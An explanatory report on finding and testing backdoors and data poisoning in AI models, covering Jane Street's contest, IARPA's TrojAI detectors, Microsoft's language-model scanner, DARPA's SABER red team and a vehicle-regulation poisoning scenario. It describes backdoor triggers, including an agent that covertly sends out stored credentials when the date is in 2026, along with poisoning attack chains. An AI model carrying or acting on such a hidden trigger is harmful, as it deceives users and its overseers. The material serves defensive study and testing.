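Having a model's weights doesn't guarantee that investigators will find a planted backdoor. In a public contest in 2026, the trading firm Jane Street challenged people to find backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. The contestant zxsimon writes in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that contestants received the full weights and an interface that showed the models' internal activity. According to the organiser's results, as relayed by another contestant, tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved a small warm-up model, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two. These counts don't give a success rate,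 and contestants had the advantage of knowing that every model had a backdoor. The warm-up was also easier than Jane Street intended, because its backdoor was meant to be triggered by the first 15 digits of pi but often fired when somebody merely mentioned pi.

Knowing the bad behaviour in advance helps a lot, but it may not be enough to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known behaviour and used the model's internals to look for a trigger based on meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They had no prompts that contained the trigger. Their methods recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

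All of these investigators were in the position of outsiders. The water utility's engineers would have the training recordings, the labels, the upload logs and last month's model, and would probably start by asking which new recordings changed the model's behaviour. A blind test of those engineers should therefore give them all of this. A test that provides only the finished model measures how well a customer could do. The utility could start with full access and withdraw it in later rounds, much as Banerjee and Aarne suggest doing with the red team's advantages. The test should also include clean models with harmless peculiarities, such as one retrained after the utility replaced a batch of sensors, so that the utility learns about false alarms.

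### TrojAI's test of automated detectors

A team that needs 160 hours for five models can't produce a reliable error rate. Testing software instead of people makes it possible to cover more models. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, did this in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe a programme built around the situation of a buyer who must decide whether to trust a finished model from an outside supplier. They use "Trojan" to mean a backdoor.

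The programme's testers built 19,264 models and tampered with about half of them. Each round of testing covered one task, such as classifying images or spotting malicious network traffic. In each round, the testers published some models with the answers for research teams to develop detectors on, and kept others secret. The teams sent their detectors to NIST, which ran them on machines without network access. Nobody could inspect the secret models by hand, so the results measure automatic tools rather than the skill of the people who wrote them. In many rounds, NIST also held back a third set of models to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the secret test through repeated submissions.

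A detector gave each model a probability p of being tampered with. At first the main score was cross-entropy, a penalty of −ln p for a tampered model and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one. A detector that always answers 50% has an average penalty of 0.69. Giving a clean model 90% has a penalty of 2.3, and giving it 100% has an infinite penalty, although both answers wrongly call the model tampered with. Teams learned to keep their answers away from 0 and 1, which improved their scores without finding any more backdoors.

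The programme therefore switched to the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen tampered model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. One detector in an August 2020 round had an AUC of 0.71, clearly better than guessing, but its average penalty was 6.19, about nine times the penalty for always answering 50%. A buyer with a single model to judge also needs a threshold for rejecting it, and the AUC doesn't show how many false alarms a given threshold would cause.

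The most successful approach overall was trigger inversion, which searches for an input that would set off a backdoor. The table shows the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for it in six of the rounds.

| Round | Secret test models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
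| Agents in a simulated world, August 2023 | 296 | 1.00 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The other main approach, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best when the detector's makers have similar clean and tampered models for comparison, but it became much less effective as models grew.

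The perfect score on large language models comes from only 12 test models. The testers could not afford to train such models from scratch, so they fine-tuned existing ones, which makes detection easier for anyone who can compare the result with the original. Only 194 of the 19,264 models, about 1%, were in the rounds for large language models.

In a follow-up test, the testers took the four detectors that had ranked the language models perfectly and ran them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Results varied widely, and the worst were roughly at the level of guessing. A patient attacker might therefore choose a weaker backdoor because it is harder to find. In an earlier round on question answering, however, weaker backdoors reduced the AUC only slightly, by a median of less than 0.05.

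False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. A clean model can learn a shortcut that behaves like a backdoor, such as associating cows with grass, and some detectors flagged these "natural" trojans or ordinary errors as tampering. Many detectors also depended on details of the round they were built for, and some that did well on one set of image models did poorly on the next. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, although the gain was less consistent on the models held back for the final check.

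In its later years the programme also tested repairs. It scored them by fidelity, the fraction of the attack success rate that the repair removed multiplied by the fraction of normal accuracy that it preserved. One method scored 0.94 on image classifiers, but the best entry in a published snapshot of the language-model leaderboard scored only 0.52. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain of having removed a backdoor completely, and they recommend several layers of defence, including careful sourcing of data and monitoring after deployment. They also call traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest language models. The 1.00 in the table suggests a much better outlook, but their assessment is more useful to a buyer because an attacker can use subtler triggers than the ones in that round.

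### Scanning language models for backdoors

Microsoft's AI Red Team has tried to build a scanner for large collections of public language models. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) observe that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. Their scanner therefore gives a model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue the text, under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger.

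The scanner collects the strings that recur in this output and adds each one to ordinary prompts. It then looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what the model would normally write. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's answers enough to justify an alarm. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest models tested, a single token of a five-token trigger worked about half the time.

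The scanner caught 36 of 41 models (88%) that had learned to repeat one hateful sentence, and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the Wilson interval, the true detection rate for the first group could be from about 74% to 95%. That range is too optimistic for other backdoors, because all 41 models shared the same trigger and sentence. The evidence on false alarms is weaker still, because a true rate as high as 23% is compatible with seeing none in 13 clean models.

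Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two others, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT, which was developed in the TrojAI programme and ranked its language models perfectly, tries to reconstruct the text the attacker wants the model to produce. ICLScan plants dummy backdoors through the prompt, on the theory that this is easier in a poisoned model.

| Scanner | What it assumes | Detection, Phi-4-mini models | Detection, Llama-3.1-8B models |
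|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's | Access to the weights, and a fixed trigger that the model has memorised | 100% | 83% |
| BAIT | A fixed text as the attacker's goal | 92% | 77% |
| ICLScan | Knowledge of the hidden behaviour | 33% | 42% |

Each column is supposed to cover 12 models, but BAIT's percentages fit a total of 13, so small differences shouldn't count for much. The makers of the winning scanner also ran the comparison, and they had poisoned most of the models themselves.

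Microsoft's scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour until its last step, which measures whether the answers have changed in a suspicious way. The researchers built one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, and other behaviours may need new ones. Microsoft says the scanner may miss some types of backdoor, such as those developers insert to identify their own models, and recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

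Another method gives investigators clues to a backdoor's trigger, but they still have to find the exact trigger themselves. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on one of the public models that Microsoft also scanned, whose trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method ranked a group of similar strings about deployment highest, although none of them set off the backdoor. Another model dropped its safety rules when a request was placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. For that model, the method pointed to role-play as an old-fashioned character.

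### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company scans 100,000 public models, of which one in 1,000 is tampered with. Its scanner detects 95% of tampered models and raises a false alarm on 2% of clean ones. It will catch 95 of the 100 tampered models, but it will also raise alarms on 1,998 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, about 4.5%, are real. In general, the share of real alarms is

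πd ÷ (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of models that are tampered with, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. In a test like TrojAI's, where half the models are tampered with, the same scanner would be right in about 98% of its alarms. A vendor could quote that figure honestly and still mislead a customer who scans public models.

Even a perfect detection rate would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 4.5% to about 4.8%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%. By the Wilson interval, showing that a scanner's rate is that low would require testing it on about 4,000 clean models without a false alarm, whereas Microsoft's test included 13.

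The company could run a second scanner on the models that raised an alarm. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, about 69% of the remaining alarms are real. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a natural trojan could fool both scanners. The company would do better to check a different kind of evidence, such as who published the model.

The number of scans matters as much as the false-alarm rate. The utility retrains one model a month, so a 2% rate would mean about one false alarm every four years. It could investigate every alarm properly, even if most were false.

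### From a tampered model to a compromised system

In the utility's five-stage attack, a scanner would add one more check on the retrained model before release. If it caught 88% of the backdoored models that reached it, the chance that an attack attempt causes a missed inspection would fall from 15% to about 2%. But Microsoft measured that rate on language models with one trigger, and the utility's model uses vibration and motor-current data. TrojAI's experience with moving detectors between tasks suggests that the utility would have to build and test its own scanner.

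A test of an agent's written answers can miss the attack. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent trained to send out stored credentials when the system date is in 2026. The agent gives the user the same reply whether or not it sends them, so only someone who examines its tool calls or the outgoing network traffic would notice. The trigger is an ordinary date, which nobody would think to filter out. A scanner could also miss a backdoor that needs a particular tool, as one in *Kerkoporta* does.

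Blind tests of models are most useful to a whole-system exercise for setting realistic expectations. They give a system's owner good reason to doubt that a prompt-only audit would find a backdoor, and to ask for a scanner's false-alarm rate before buying it. They don't show whether an attacker could get a tampered model into the system, or what staff would do about an alarm. The red team could test both by sending a backdoored model and several clean ones through the approval process for a copy of the model store. The referee would record which models set off the scanner, who saw the alarm, and whether that person stopped the release.

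## DARPA's red team for military AI systems

A test on a copied pipeline leaves out the weather, terrain and movement a vehicle encounters in use. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, is building a red team to attack military AI under those conditions. Its programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), covers driverless ground vehicles and rotary-wing drones. The team may attack their training data as well as their sensors and software, but it starts with vehicles that already exist.

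### The gap between the laboratory and the field

According to *SABER*, DARPA's web page for the programme, researchers showed as early as 2014 that someone who controls an AI model's input can manipulate the model. Later attacks included data poisoning, printed patches that fool a camera, and model theft. Most of these experiments took place in simulations or orderly physical settings. DARPA concludes that the security risks of battlefield AI remain "largely unknown".

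The programme's call for proposals, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), gives two reasons why laboratory results could mislead the military. Experimenters often give themselves access to the model's weights or direct control of its data, which a real attacker would first have to gain. They also tend to work with single, carefully controlled inputs, whereas a camera on a moving vehicle records an object as distance, angle and lighting change. DARPA therefore treats the published results as an upper bound on what an attack could do in practice.

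Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, says in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that an enemy who combines several attacks might do more damage than any single experiment suggests. He also told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that earlier work was "overly focused on the model" and neglected the rest of the pipeline.

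The Pentagon has long tested the cybersecurity of its weapons in phases, ending with a simulated attack under realistic conditions. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation to prospective contractors (Bastian, 2025), compares these phases with those for AI security, which stop after an isolated search for weaknesses. This is partly due to a lack of money and skills. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reports that the Pentagon's chief weapons testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for AI and several other technologies.

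### What the red team may attack

The red team can change the vehicle's surroundings, for instance with a printed pattern. It can also use AI-specific attacks, break into computers, or use electronic warfare, which disrupts sensors by directing energy such as radio waves at them. The team can combine these methods, and DARPA calls a sequence of such steps an "AI kill chain".

Every attack chain must work through the AI. In DARPA's examples, a team may break into a computer and change a model's weights so that the vehicle steers wrongly, but it may not take over the steering directly. This rule keeps the exercise from becoming another conventional cybersecurity test. But a good result would not show that the vehicle is secure, because a real enemy would be free to take over the steering directly.

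The programme also leaves out generative AI. It covers models that interpret data, such as those that recognise objects in a camera image, because the military expects to use them widely in the near term. The results on poisoned language models and coding agents may not apply to these models.

Bastian's presentation marks eight places where an attacker could interfere with an example system, a drone that identifies targets. The table's right-hand column adds an explanation of how each attack relates to training.

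| Attack in the presentation | Relation to training |
|---|---|
| Change the surroundings to poison training data | Data poisoning without any break-in |
| Manipulate the sensors | Can poison data if engineers later train on the recordings |
| Corrupt the feed from sensors to the data pipeline | Can poison data in the same way |
| Enter the database and poison the data | Data poisoning |
| Manipulate the model directly to poison it | Model poisoning |
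| Degrade the data that reaches the finished model | None |
| Probe the model to copy it or recreate its training data | Steals information, which may help a later attack |
| Add a backdoor trigger or a deceptive patch to the scene | A trigger works only if someone planted the backdoor earlier |

The first attack in the table is easy to overlook. A vehicle that records its drives to train later models will also record whatever an enemy has left beside the road. The enemy could therefore influence the next model without touching a computer, but would have little control over how engineers label the recordings.

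### A chain that starts in the data store

In DARPA's clearest example of a training-phase attack, an intruder gets into a data store and alters the data that engineers use to retrain a vehicle's perception models. The retrained models then perform worse in one particular environment but still do well on test ranges.

In an attack on a ground vehicle, the red team could break into the data store and change the labels on a few hundred images of forest tracks, so that shaded ground counts as an obstacle. Engineers would then retrain the model and evaluate it on open desert, where it would work normally, before packaging the new version and sending it to the vehicle. The forest and the number of images are invented, but the steps follow the programme's documents.

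In a forest, the model then detects obstacles that aren't there. According to Bastian's presentation, such an error would first distort the vehicle's map of its surroundings, then its estimate of which ground it can cross, and finally its route and speed. The vehicle would slow down or stop, and a convoy behind it might have to stop too.

The chain can fail at any step. The data store may reject the intruder, a filter may discard the altered labels, or the evaluation may happen to include a forest. The vehicle may also carry a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light and may show that the track is clear. When a prospective contractor asked whether defeating one sensor would be enough, DARPA replied in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the team would have to consider several.

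In a variation on the chain, the team would plant a backdoor whose trigger is a painted board beside the track. The team could then control when the vehicle fails, but the board would have to activate the backdoor in dust, in glare and while the vehicle is moving.

### Two exercises

DARPA plans a 24-month programme. It starts with four months of preparation, followed by a nine-month exercise with ground vehicles, a nine-month exercise with drones, and two months to finish the tools and documents. Each exercise includes four experiments lasting about a week each, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months.

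| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive across terrain to a destination | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| What the red team tries to reduce | Average speed | Share of missions completed |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, heat sensors, GPS, lidar, radar | Cameras, possibly heat sensors |
| Movement | Along fairly predictable paths | In any direction |
| Planned location | US West Coast | US East Coast |

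The exercises are meant to test Bastian's hypothesis that a red team with up-to-date methods and tools from all four fields can assess battlefield AI more effectively than a team without them. In the first experiment of each exercise, the red team uses only existing tools, which gives DARPA a baseline. In the other three, it also uses what the contractors have built.

A weakness of this design is that the team gains experience along with its new tools. By the ninth month, it will have had three earlier experiments to learn how the vehicle behaves, and might do better even with the old tools. DARPA could check this by having the team repeat the baseline attacks at the end, or by giving the old tools to a second team with the same experience of the vehicle. The public plan includes neither check. The baseline may also be easy to beat, since DARPA expects little or nothing from the contractors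 at the first event.

### How DARPA scores the red team

The measure of success is AI red team effectiveness, defined as

effectiveness = 1 ÷ (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C),

where P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without the attack. T is the time it takes to prepare and deliver the attack, and C is the cost, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights θ add up to one and express how much each part matters. A higher score means that the team did more damage, worked faster or spent less. The targets are increases over the baseline of 10% in the third month, 20% in the sixth and 40% in the ninth.

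The same improvement in the score can have different causes. Suppose performance counts for half, and time (T) and cost (C) count for a quarter each. In the baseline, the attacked vehicle drives at 80% of its normal speed, and T and C are both 0.6. The score is 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.15 + 0.15), or about 1.43, so the 40% target is a score of 2. The team could reach it by slowing the vehicle to 40% of its normal speed without changing T or C. It could also reach it by cutting T and C to 0.2 while the vehicle still drives at 80%. A commander would want to know which of these happened, so any report needs to show the three parts separately.

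Chance could also produce an apparent success. Suppose that only performance counts, that an unattacked drone completes all of its missions, and that an attacked one completes 14 of 20 in the baseline. The attack would pass the 10% target if the drone completed 12 or fewer of the next 20. Even if the attack had not improved and the true completion rate was still 70%, this would happen about 23% of the time. The solicitation does not specify a number of runs, and a week in the field may not allow many.

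The score also puts poisoning at a disadvantage. A printed patch works as soon as it comes into the vehicle's view, whereas poisoned data has no effect until engineers retrain the model. If the wait counts towards T, the team has a reason to prefer patches. That preference would be realistic for an enemy who improvises during a battle, but a foreign intelligence service could prepare for years. DARPA can adjust the weights between the two exercises, and it plans to study how stealthy the attacks are, but the formula has no term for stealth.

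The presentation also contains two mistakes that matter for anyone reusing the measure. For drones, it divides the failure rate under attack by the normal success rate, so a more damaging attack would lower the score. The definition in the solicitation avoids this problem. The presentation also calls the inverse of the score a stand-in for security risk. The score itself would be a better choice, because its inverse falls as attacks become cheaper and more harmful.

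### Who forms the red team

DARPA asked companies and universities to supply parts of a red team, not complete ones. Several contractors develop attack techniques, and one contractor combines these in a common toolkit. A government team, which may include staff from national laboratories and federally funded research centres, then plans the attack chains and carries them out. The contractors and the government team make up the AI red team. The blue teams come from existing research programmes and provide the vehicles.

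This arrangement gives DARPA a mix of skills that few companies have. A firm that specialises in break-ins could apply without knowing how to print a deceptive patch, because DARPA planned to bring in other contractors with the missing expertise. The arrangement also addresses the shortage of people who know both machine learning and intrusion. Eventually, Bastian wants a software agent to recommend which techniques to use against a given system.

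The government team designs the exercises, conducts the attacks and evaluates the results, and the effectiveness score mainly measures the team's own performance. An outside evaluator would make a reported improvement more convincing.

At least three contractors have joined. Procurement records show that Lockheed Martin's contract is worth up to $4,699,075 (HigherGov, *HR001126CE029*, 2026) and BAE Systems' is worth up to $3,888,370 (HigherGov, *HR001126CE030*, 2026). Both contracts run from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028, and both records list 51 bids. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract. Kitware leads work on physical attacks, with Scientific Systems Company as its partner.

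These are small sums by military standards. HigherGov estimates that the Lockheed Martin contract pays for about 11 full-time staff and the BAE contract for about 9. According to the BAE award notice, reprinted in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), DARPA reimburses costs instead of paying a fixed price because the research is too uncertain for accurate cost estimates.

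When a prospective contractor asked about defence, DARPA answered that SABER was interested in assessing vulnerabilities and "is not interested in defense". The red team will share feedback with the blue teams, but making their vehicles more robust is outside the programme. The headline of Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) is therefore misleading, because it suggests that BAE will build defences.

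DARPA had planned to start in November 2025, but the Lockheed Martin and BAE contracts began about three months later. If the schedule is counted from February 2026, the ground exercise should run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. Three of the four ground experiments should therefore have taken place by the end of November 2026. As of early December, neither DARPA nor the contractors appear to have published any results or confirmed that the exercise is on schedule.

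### Whether poisoning is in scope

SABER examines vehicles that other programmes have developed and the military could deploy within one to three years. Most of their training is therefore over before the red team arrives, but poisoning is still in scope because each exercise includes a working pipeline for training or retraining the model. DARPA allows the government team to manipulate all of it, including the data pipeline and the model development tools.

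One prospective contractor asked whether the blue team would definitely retrain on data that the red team had poisoned. DARPA gave no guarantee but said "we will test poisoned data pipelines." The lack of a guarantee makes the exercise more realistic, provided that the blue team retrains at all. The report has to distinguish between a filter rejecting the poisoned data, which means the defence worked, and nobody retraining during the exercise, which leaves it unknown whether the poison would have worked.

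The rules on access to the training data are less clear. The solicitation rules out giving the team database passwords or the model's weights in advance, so the team has to gain access as part of the attack. But DARPA writes in its published answers that it plans to vary access from "white-box", where the attacker knows the model's inner workings, through "gray-box" and "black-box" to "hidden-box", where the attacker presumably cannot even query the model. Perhaps the team will receive more help in some runs than in others, much like in the rounds that Banerjee and Aarne propose.

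### What a late exercise can and cannot reveal

An exercise on a finished vehicle can show whether an intruder can reach the retraining data, whether the engineers' checks catch changes to that data, and whether the retrained model slows the vehicle. These results remain useful after the vehicle enters service because retraining continues.

The exercise is much less likely to reveal that someone poisoned the original training data years earlier. The effectiveness score compares an attacked vehicle with the same vehicle before the attack. If a real enemy had already planted a backdoor, it would be present both before and after the red team's attack, and DARPA would treat the compromised vehicle as the healthy baseline. The red team would also probably not know the backdoor's trigger. Finding such a backdoor would take a different kind of investigation, with access to the original data and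 the people who collected it.

Some repairs are still easy at this stage. The owner can restrict who may edit the data store or add forests to the evaluation, and may be able to retrain quickly. A questioner named RACER, a DARPA programme for off-road driving, as the source of the ground vehicle, and DARPA's answer did not correct this. *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, reports that RACER's software can adapt a model to new terrain in about a day, where earlier systems often needed weeks. Such a short retraining cycle would fit into a week-long experiment, but it would also give an attacker frequent opportunities and leave engineers less time to inspect new data.

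However, quick adaptation may leave an old backdoor in place, and engineers would then have to retrain from clean data. If they kept no record of where each recording came from, they might have to collect much of the data again by driving over the same kinds of terrain. Changing the sensor or base model would also be expensive, because developers would have to retest the whole vehicle and update every copy already in service.

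An exercise during design, as Majumdar and colleagues recommend, could avoid some of these drawbacks. But testers can't measure speed from a design, and an early laboratory test would recreate the gap that DARPA is trying to close. The data store and its filters can be tested as soon as they exist, but the complete chain can't be tested until there is a vehicle. Bastian's plan for future testing allows this staged approach, since it places the AI red team in the last phase of development and in the operational tests that follow.

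### Where the findings go

DARPA names three organisations that should take over the results: the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E); US Cyber Command; and the Army office that buys simulation, training and test equipment. The list is not exhaustive, and SIGNAL Media adds the National Security Agency as a partner. The government team will compile the attack methods and the lessons it has learned for these organisations.

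These organisations can use the tools to test other systems, but most of them don't build the vehicles. The programme office that buys a vehicle has the contract with the developer, so it would usually be responsible for a repair. The blue teams will receive feedback, but the public plan neither requires anyone to fix a weakness nor provides money for a retest. A poisoning finding could therefore improve the Pentagon's test methods without the tested vehicle being fixed.

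Much of this work will happen out of public view. DARPA expects work at classification levels up to SECRET, and contractors need its permission to publish anything about the programme. DARPA says the results could disclose how military systems perform. The secrecy is understandable, since a working attack chain would be as useful to an enemy as to a tester, but it means that a lack of published results is not evidence of success or failure.

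A public summary could appear in DOT&E's annual report. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March 2026, covers a year that ended four months before the Lockheed Martin and BAE contracts began. The next edition's reporting year ended on 30 September 2026, so it could cover only the first two ground experiments, if they took place on time.

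## Vehicles: from a poisoning finding to the cybersecurity management system

DARPA's plan doesn't require anyone to repair the vehicles its red team defeats. But in countries that apply UN Regulation 155, a carmaker can't get a new type of car approved until it has shown an authority how it finds and treats cyber risks, and it has to keep reporting afterwards. The regulation's list of threats doesn't mention machine learning, so a carmaker that discovers a way to poison its training data has to decide for itself how to classify the finding.

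### Two approvals

The current text of *UN Regulation No. 155* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2025) requires an approval authority to audit the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system (CSMS) first, and then assess each vehicle type. Vehicles of the same type share a designation and the essential aspects of their electronics.

The regulation defines a cybersecurity management system (CSMS) as "a systematic risk-based approach defining organisational processes, responsibilities and governance to treat risk" from cyber threats and to protect vehicles against attack. To get a certificate, the manufacturer must show how it identifies, rates and treats risks, tests vehicles, and keeps the risk assessment current. It must also show how it monitors for attacks, responds to them and manages its dependence on suppliers. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can withdraw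 it sooner.

These processes must cover a vehicle type from development until the last car of that type is taken out of use. The regulation defines the development phase as "the period before a vehicle type is type approved". This definition has no starting point, so it arguably includes collecting and labelling the first training images, even if that happened years before anyone designed the car.

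For each vehicle type, the manufacturer exhaustively assesses the risks, treats them and does "appropriate and sufficient testing" before approval. This testing could include a red-team exercise, but the regulation doesn't require one. The authority, or a test organisation working for it, then checks the documents and tests a vehicle. It tests only a sample of the security measures, concentrating on risks that the manufacturer rated as high. Its tests could therefore easily miss a poisoning risk that the manufacturer rated as low.

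After approval, the manufacturer reports at least once a year on attacks and on whether its security measures still work. The authority can demand improvements. According to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, last updated in May 2026, assessors also interview the people involved, which is unusual for vehicle rules. In the EU, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to existing ones since July 2024.

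### A threat list without training data

An annex to the regulation lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, from dishonest staff to falsified airbag settings. It doesn't mention training data or AI models. The word "backdoors" appears, but it means a hidden way into a server. The table shows the entries closest to an attack on training.

| Entry in the list | How well it fits |
|---|---|
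| Staff abuse their access to back-end servers | Fits an insider who changes labels, if the training store counts as a server "related to vehicles in the field" |
| Someone manipulates software before an update, and the update process itself works correctly | Fits a poisoned model, if learned weights count as software |
| A supplier's hardware or software enables an attack | Fits a tampered base model |
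| Someone manipulates the information a sensor collects | Fits a staged roadside scene only loosely, because nobody touches the sensor |

Manufacturers must still consider poisoning despite the omission, because they must also assess "any other relevant risk". In practice, though, an auditor who goes through the listed threats one by one won't come across poisoning unless somebody thinks of it. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, talks in May 2026 on amending the regulation dealt with other matters, such as vehicles that several companies build in stages.

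The annex also pairs threats with security measures. For software manipulated before an update, it prescribes secure update procedures. These would deliver a poisoned model, intact and correctly signed, to every car, much as LiteLLM's own release process signed a malicious version. If a listed measure is insufficient, the regulation requires the manufacturer to find another, and a red team's finding can provide evidence that the measure is insufficient.

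### The "SHOP" sign

*Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes five hypothetical attacks on self-driving cars, including a poisoning attack that requires no break-in. Dede, Naydenov and colleagues wrote the report for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

The attacker puts up a sign shaped like a stop sign that reads "SHOP". A passing car can't identify the sign with confidence, so it stops as a precaution and reports the incident to the manufacturer. A human reviewer sees that it isn't a real traffic sign and labels it "do not stop". The attacker repeats this with other cars to make the next model more likely to learn that label. After the manufacturer sends the retrained model to its cars, the attacker uses a sticker to turn the T on a real stop sign into an H, and the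 cars drive past without stopping.

The reviewer's label is correct, because a board reading "SHOP" isn't a stop sign. A search for wrong labels would therefore find nothing. The harm comes from what the model learns from the example, which amounts to a backdoor triggered by a single altered letter.

Dede and colleagues rate the impact as high and expect the attack to affect the whole fleet. In their view, the manufacturer could detect the attack easily if it carefully validated the incidents its cars report, but finding the flaw inside the trained model could be difficult. They ran an experiment for a different scenario, in which a sticker-like change to an image made a model read a "keep right" sign as "priority road". They didn't test the "SHOP" attack, so their report doesn't show how many signs it would take. A model that has already seen thousands of dirty or vandalised stop signs might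 not learn what the attack is meant to teach it.

### From scenario to finding

A fictional manufacturer asks its red team to find out. On a private road, the team puts up "SHOP" boards in six places and drives past them in three test cars. The cars send 120 images to a copy of the review queue, where the team mixes them with ordinary reports. The reviewers label 90 of the images "do not stop" and discard the other 30. Engineers then retrain a copy of the model.

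The retrained model fails to recognise 46 of 50 stop signs with the altered letter, compared with 3 of 50 for the old model. It recognises normal stop signs as well as before. A test car using the retrained model drives past an altered sign in 12 of 20 approaches, while with the old model it stops every time. The attack success rate is 92% for the model and 60% for the car (95% interval about 39% to 78%).

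The manufacturer enters the finding in its risk register, the list of risks it has decided to track. It rates the risk using the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) from ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle industry's cybersecurity standard. The Vehicle Certification Agency considers the requirements of Regulation 155 a close match for this standard. The table shows how the finding moves from the TARA to the audit, with illustrative ratings.

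| Step | Entry for the "SHOP" finding |
|---|---|
| Asset | Images from the road, their labels, and the model trained on them |
| Damage | A car fails to stop at a junction and hits someone |
| Attack path | Staged signs → reports from cars → review → retraining → update → altered stop sign |
| Impact (illustrative) | Severe |
| Ease of attack (illustrative) | Medium |
| Risk value (illustrative) | 4 out of 5 |
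| Treatment | Reduce the risk |
| Security requirements | A second reviewer checks images that teach the car not to stop; the car stops at every stop line on its map |
| Retest | Repeat the staged signs, then test the map check with the poisoned model |
| Audit evidence | Test reports, old and new ratings, the decision and who made it, and versions of the data and model |

The impact rating is the easiest to defend, because a collision at a junction can kill. The rating for ease of attack is more debatable. ISO/SAE 21434 lets analysts judge it by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker needs. Printed boards are cheap and anyone can use public roads, which suggests a high rating. However, the attacker must wait for the next retraining and know something about how the reviewers work. "Medium" is a compromise, and another analyst could reasonably choose "high".

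A simpler method in the standard considers only how close the attacker has to get, and treats attacks that need physical access as the hardest. An analyst using this method might give the "SHOP" attack the lowest feasibility rating because someone has to stand at the roadside, even though the poisoned model would reach every car. The risk value also doesn't show how many cars an attack affects. Dede and colleagues rate that number separately, and the manufacturer should at least note it in the register.

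### Treatment and retest

The manufacturer could avoid the risk by no longer training on reports from the road, but it would lose many of the rare cases that its model can learn most from. It therefore decides to reduce the risk.

Dede and colleagues suggest making the model more robust, adding redundant hardware and having signs authenticate themselves to cars. A second camera would help little if its images went to the same model, and authentication would require road authorities to replace their signs. For their sticker scenario, they also suggest comparing signs with a digital map stored in the car. The map comparison is a better first step for the manufacturer because it limits the damage from a camera's mistake, whatever the cause.

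To make the requirements testable, the manufacturer specifies that a car must stop in more than 99% of approaches to a mapped stop line with an altered sign. The second reviewer must see where each image came from and how many similar images came from the same place, since 20 "SHOP" boards in six places look more suspicious than a single board.

In the retest, the red team stages its signs again with different lettering. The two reviewers reject 110 of the 120 images, and the other ten don't noticeably change the retrained model. To test the map check on its own, the team installs the old poisoned model in a test car. The car stops on all 400 approaches to mapped junctions, so the upper limit of the 95% interval for its failure rate is just under 1%.

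The team also tests the car with a temporary stop sign at roadworks. The sign isn't on the map, and with the poisoned model the car drives past it without stopping about as often as before. The manufacturer lowers the ease of attack for mapped junctions to "low" and the risk value to 3. The impact remains severe because neither measure makes a collision less harmful. Temporary signs get their own entry in the register because only the reviewers protect the cars there.

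Regulation 155 requires documents that describe the risks, security measures, tests and test results before a vehicle type can be approved. The manufacturer may keep further material itself if the authority can inspect it, but must then preserve it for at least ten years after production of that type ends. This includes any version of the training data or model that the manufacturer keeps and shows the authority as evidence.

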